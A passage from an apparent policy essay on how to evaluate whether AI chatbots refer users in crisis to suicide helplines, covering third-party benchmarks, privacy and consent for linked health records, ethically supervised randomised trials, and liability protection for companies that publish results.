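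These tests are fast enough to run on every new model, which matters because Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions of all five chatbots they could compare stopped making referrals sooner than older versions did. But a simulated user can't call a crisis line, so the tests can't measure whether referrals lead more people to contact one or affect later outcomes.

AI companies also shouldn't be the only ones running these evaluations. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement at their workshop that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own standards. Participants wanted shared benchmarks and a trusted third party that could store sensitive conversations and let researchers study them.

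### Privacy and consent

Measuring referrals requires collecting information about people at their most vulnerable. Hanson points out that a company's guess about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. Some users may also avoid mentioning suicide if they think researchers are watching.

Most of the proposed measures need very little personal data. A code shared by thousands of people reveals nothing about any one of them, as long as the crisis line reports only totals and leaves out very small groups. Existing services already limit the data they keep. Find Helpline's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the directory, which ThroughLine runs, immediately anonymises the details it collects from visitors and doesn't track individual users.

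Linking records is more intrusive and should require explicit consent. The third party could match participants to health and death records and give the company only the totals for each group. If the study also enrolled users who had never mentioned suicide, being on the list wouldn't reveal that someone had mentioned it. People who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree, so the results would apply only to people willing to take part. Hanson warns that if people who use AI for mental health support withhold their data or later withdraw it, developers may lose information about the very users they need to understand. Researchers should compare the results with the anonymous totals.

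Companies already change their chatbots' banners and models without random assignment, so they learn little about which version helps. A randomised comparison exposes users in crisis to the same changes and makes harm easier to detect, though some people will object to any experiment on these users. An ethics board should approve both versions beforehand, and independent monitors should be able to stop the trial if either seems to be causing harm. The chatbot should give anyone in immediate danger the strongest response it has, whichever group they are in.

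Companies may also resist because evidence of harm could be used against them in court. Hanson suggests that lawmakers clarify when companies trying to balance users' safety and privacy are protected from liability. This protection could depend on publishing the results, including bad ones. It should not extend to a company that keeps using a referral after finding that it causes harm.
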